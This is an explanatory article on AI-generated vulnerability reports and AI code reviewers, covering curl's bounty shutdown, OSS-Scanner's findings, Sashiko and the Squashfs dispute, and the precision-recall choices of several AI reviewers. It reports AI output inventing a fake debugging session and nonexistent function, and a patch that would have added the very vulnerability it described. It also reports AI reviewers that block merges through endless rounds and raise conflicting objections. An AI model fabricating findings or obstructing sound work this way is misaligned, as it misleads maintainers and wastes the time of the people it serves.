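The maintainers of curl have dealt with both spurious security reports and too many accurate ones. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an LWN article, covers a February 2026 talk by curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg. He said that about one in six security reports had once described a real vulnerability, but the share had fallen to one in 20 or 30. A report from May 2025 described an HTTP/3 exploit in convincing detail and included output from a debugging session, but the session was fake and the function named in it did not exist in curl.

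The bounty had paid from $500 to $10,000 per vulnerability, and Stenberg suspected that reporters were sending these claims for the money. A reporter could ask a model for a security problem, have it make the problem sound terrible, and submit the result with almost no effort. Most of the work caused by a false alarm fell to the maintainers, so reporters had little reason to be careful. curl shut the programme down on February 1, 2026.

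By April, the invented reports had largely stopped. Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15–16%, and that many more of the rest described ordinary bugs. Maintainers of other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, so better tools probably explain much of the improvement. The curl project has not brought back its bounty, and ending it may also have helped.

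Better reports did not reduce curl's workload. The project received more than one report a day in May, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*). During one stretch in October, about ten arrived each day (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*). The project then began to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public instead of privately. A team with a fixed number of reviewers therefore can't assume that every false alarm does the same harm, since each additional report delays the others.

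Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that every recent report has involved AI, and that the reports are typically correct but far too long. The models still often misjudge whether a bug is a vulnerability and how severe it is, though Stenberg adds that human reporters do too.

In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one batch. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts on them.

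| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| The reverse of the truth | 1 |

Precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count as defects and 91% if ordinary bugs count too. The curl project had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. The last finding in the table was potentially the most harmful, because its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding described.

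### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

Sashiko, a language-model reviewer that Google pays to run, comments on proposed changes to the Linux kernel. Its developers tested it on changes that human reviewers had accepted but that later needed fixes. It found about half of the bugs, according to Paf.

The rate of spurious comments is less clear. Sashiko's documentation estimates, from limited manual checks, that false positives are "well within 20% range" and that most of them fall in a grey zone. The maintainer Andrew Morton cited a hit rate of about 60% in a dispute over whether to make Sashiko mandatory for memory-management code. But bexelbie (2026) explains in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* that this figure counts reviews, and a review can contain several comments. If every review had three comments, and 60% of reviews had one correct comment while the rest had none, only 20% of the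 comments would be correct.

In a discussion on LWN (2026), one reader argued that a false positive can be useful because it can reveal that the code needs an explanation. Another replied that somebody still has to work through each one.

Strict review creates more work when a developer has to satisfy several reviewers. In November 2026, Phillip Lougher, who maintains the Squashfs file system, submitted 23 patches after a wave of AI-generated reports. Four fixed problems the reports had identified, and the rest came from Lougher's own reading and testing. Lougher (2026) explained in *Squashfs* that some variables had deliberately small types to stop AI reviewers from warning about overflow. A human reviewer then objected to those types, and Lougher called the result "an endless cycle of changes which get nowhere".

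Two AI reviewers also gave conflicting feedback. Lougher had added a check on block sizes that Sashiko recommended, but Morton then ran a further review with Claude Fable, which flagged the check as a problem. OpenNET's *Мэйнтейнер SquashFS оказался на грани ухода из-за AI-рецензирования патчей* (2026) reports that Lougher said he was close to giving up maintaining Squashfs in the kernel. Yet Fable had also found a real crash in code that prints debugging information. Morton fixed the crash and treated most of Fable's other comments as optional.

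Under a veto rule, such a dispute may have no solution, because satisfying one reviewer makes the other object. A team that uses two reviewers needs someone who can overrule either one. The crash shows why the team should not simply ignore the second reviewer.

### Code reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI deliberately makes its code reviewer report fewer issues than it could. According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), telling GPT-5 to list every possible issue gives high recall but lowers precision, while asking only for serious bugs that the developer would surely fix has the opposite effect. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) says OpenAI chose precision over recall to keep developers' trust.

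Trębacz reports that authors at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. Neither figure measures precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. The figures also don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

The trade-off can be improved, however. OpenAI found that letting the reviewer search the whole repository and run code raised both recall and precision, so the extra access must have made the reviewer better at telling defects from correct code. A team whose reviewer sees only the changed lines should probably try adding this access before assigning a harsher role.

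GitHub's reviewer also seems to favour precision. According to a note by the AI agent Foma (2026), the "Balanced" version of Copilot Code Review ranked first on GitHub's ReviewBench on October 11, 2026. It found only 26% of the confirmed issues, but its precision was 87.8%, or about one wrong finding for every seven right ones.

Anthropic's Claude Code team lets its reviewer block merges. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes agents that search for bugs in parallel and verifiers that vote on each finding. The system ranks the surviving findings by severity, and a separate review looks for security problems. One open finding from either review is enough to block the merge. The verifiers matter because a false alarm can hold up a merge unnecessarily.

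From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. This suggests that moving most of the reading to machines did not let more serious defects through. But the team also relies on tests, gradual releases and fast rollbacks, so the reviewer may not have caused the drop. The revert rate also doesn't measure the time lost to false alarms.

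A blocking reviewer can also keep finding new objections. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. It also describes a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Suppose each round has an independent chance *f* of producing a false alarm, and a sound change can merge only after a round without one. The average number of rounds is then 1/(1 − *f*), which is 1.1 for the neutral reviewer in the 200-item example and 1.4 for the harsher one. If even harsher instructions raise *f* to 90%, the average is ten.

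### Controls other than the wording

A team can filter the reviewer's findings by severity or confidence without changing its instruction. Severity is how much harm a defect would do if real, and confidence is how likely it is to be real. The two need different treatment because a spelling mistake can be certain but trivial, while a possible data leak can be doubtful but still worth checking.

The threshold given earlier for stated costs, *A*/(*A* + *M*), combines them if *M* varies with the severity of the finding.

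| Cost of missing the defect, relative to a false alarm | Report if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 100 times | 1% |

A severity threshold alone can remove much of the noise, but it works only as well as the severity ratings. OSS-Scanner rated one of its 45 findings for curl as medium and the other 44 as low. If curl had accepted only medium findings and above, it would have received one report, of a real vulnerability, and missed the other four vulnerabilities and all 36 ordinary bugs. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the maintainers value fixing problems that, as Stenberg notes, no user had ever run into.

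A confidence cut-off is easier to tune than the prompt's wording, because the team can try different values on stored results without running the model again. The cut-off works only if real findings score higher than spurious ones. The validator votes that Nie and colleagues counted are more useful for this than a model's stated confidence, which barely varied in the restaurant audit.

OpenAI built an early control of this kind into CriticGPT, a model it trained to criticise code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a search procedure made the model write several critiques by having it quote suspicious passages and comment on them. It then chose the critique with the highest total of two parts:

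score from a reward model + bonus × number of quoted passages

The reward model predicts how highly people would rate a critique. Suppose one critique has a reward score of 2.0 and quotes two passages, while another has a score of 1.7 and quotes five. The search chooses the first if there is no bonus for quoting, but a bonus of 0.2 per passage brings the totals to 2.4 and 2.7, so it chooses the second. A larger bonus therefore favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist.

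People rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught a particular planted bug and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks.

Strictness can also vary with the work. Anthropic's Claude Code team uses a classifier to decide whether a change needs zero, one or two human approvals, and some parts of the code always require human approval. A team could choose its reviewer's cut-off similarly, setting it low for code that handles passwords, where a missed defect does more harm, and higher for an internal script that is easy to repair. It would need to measure recall and false alarms separately for each kind of code, because both the base rate of defects and the reviewer's sensitivity may differ.
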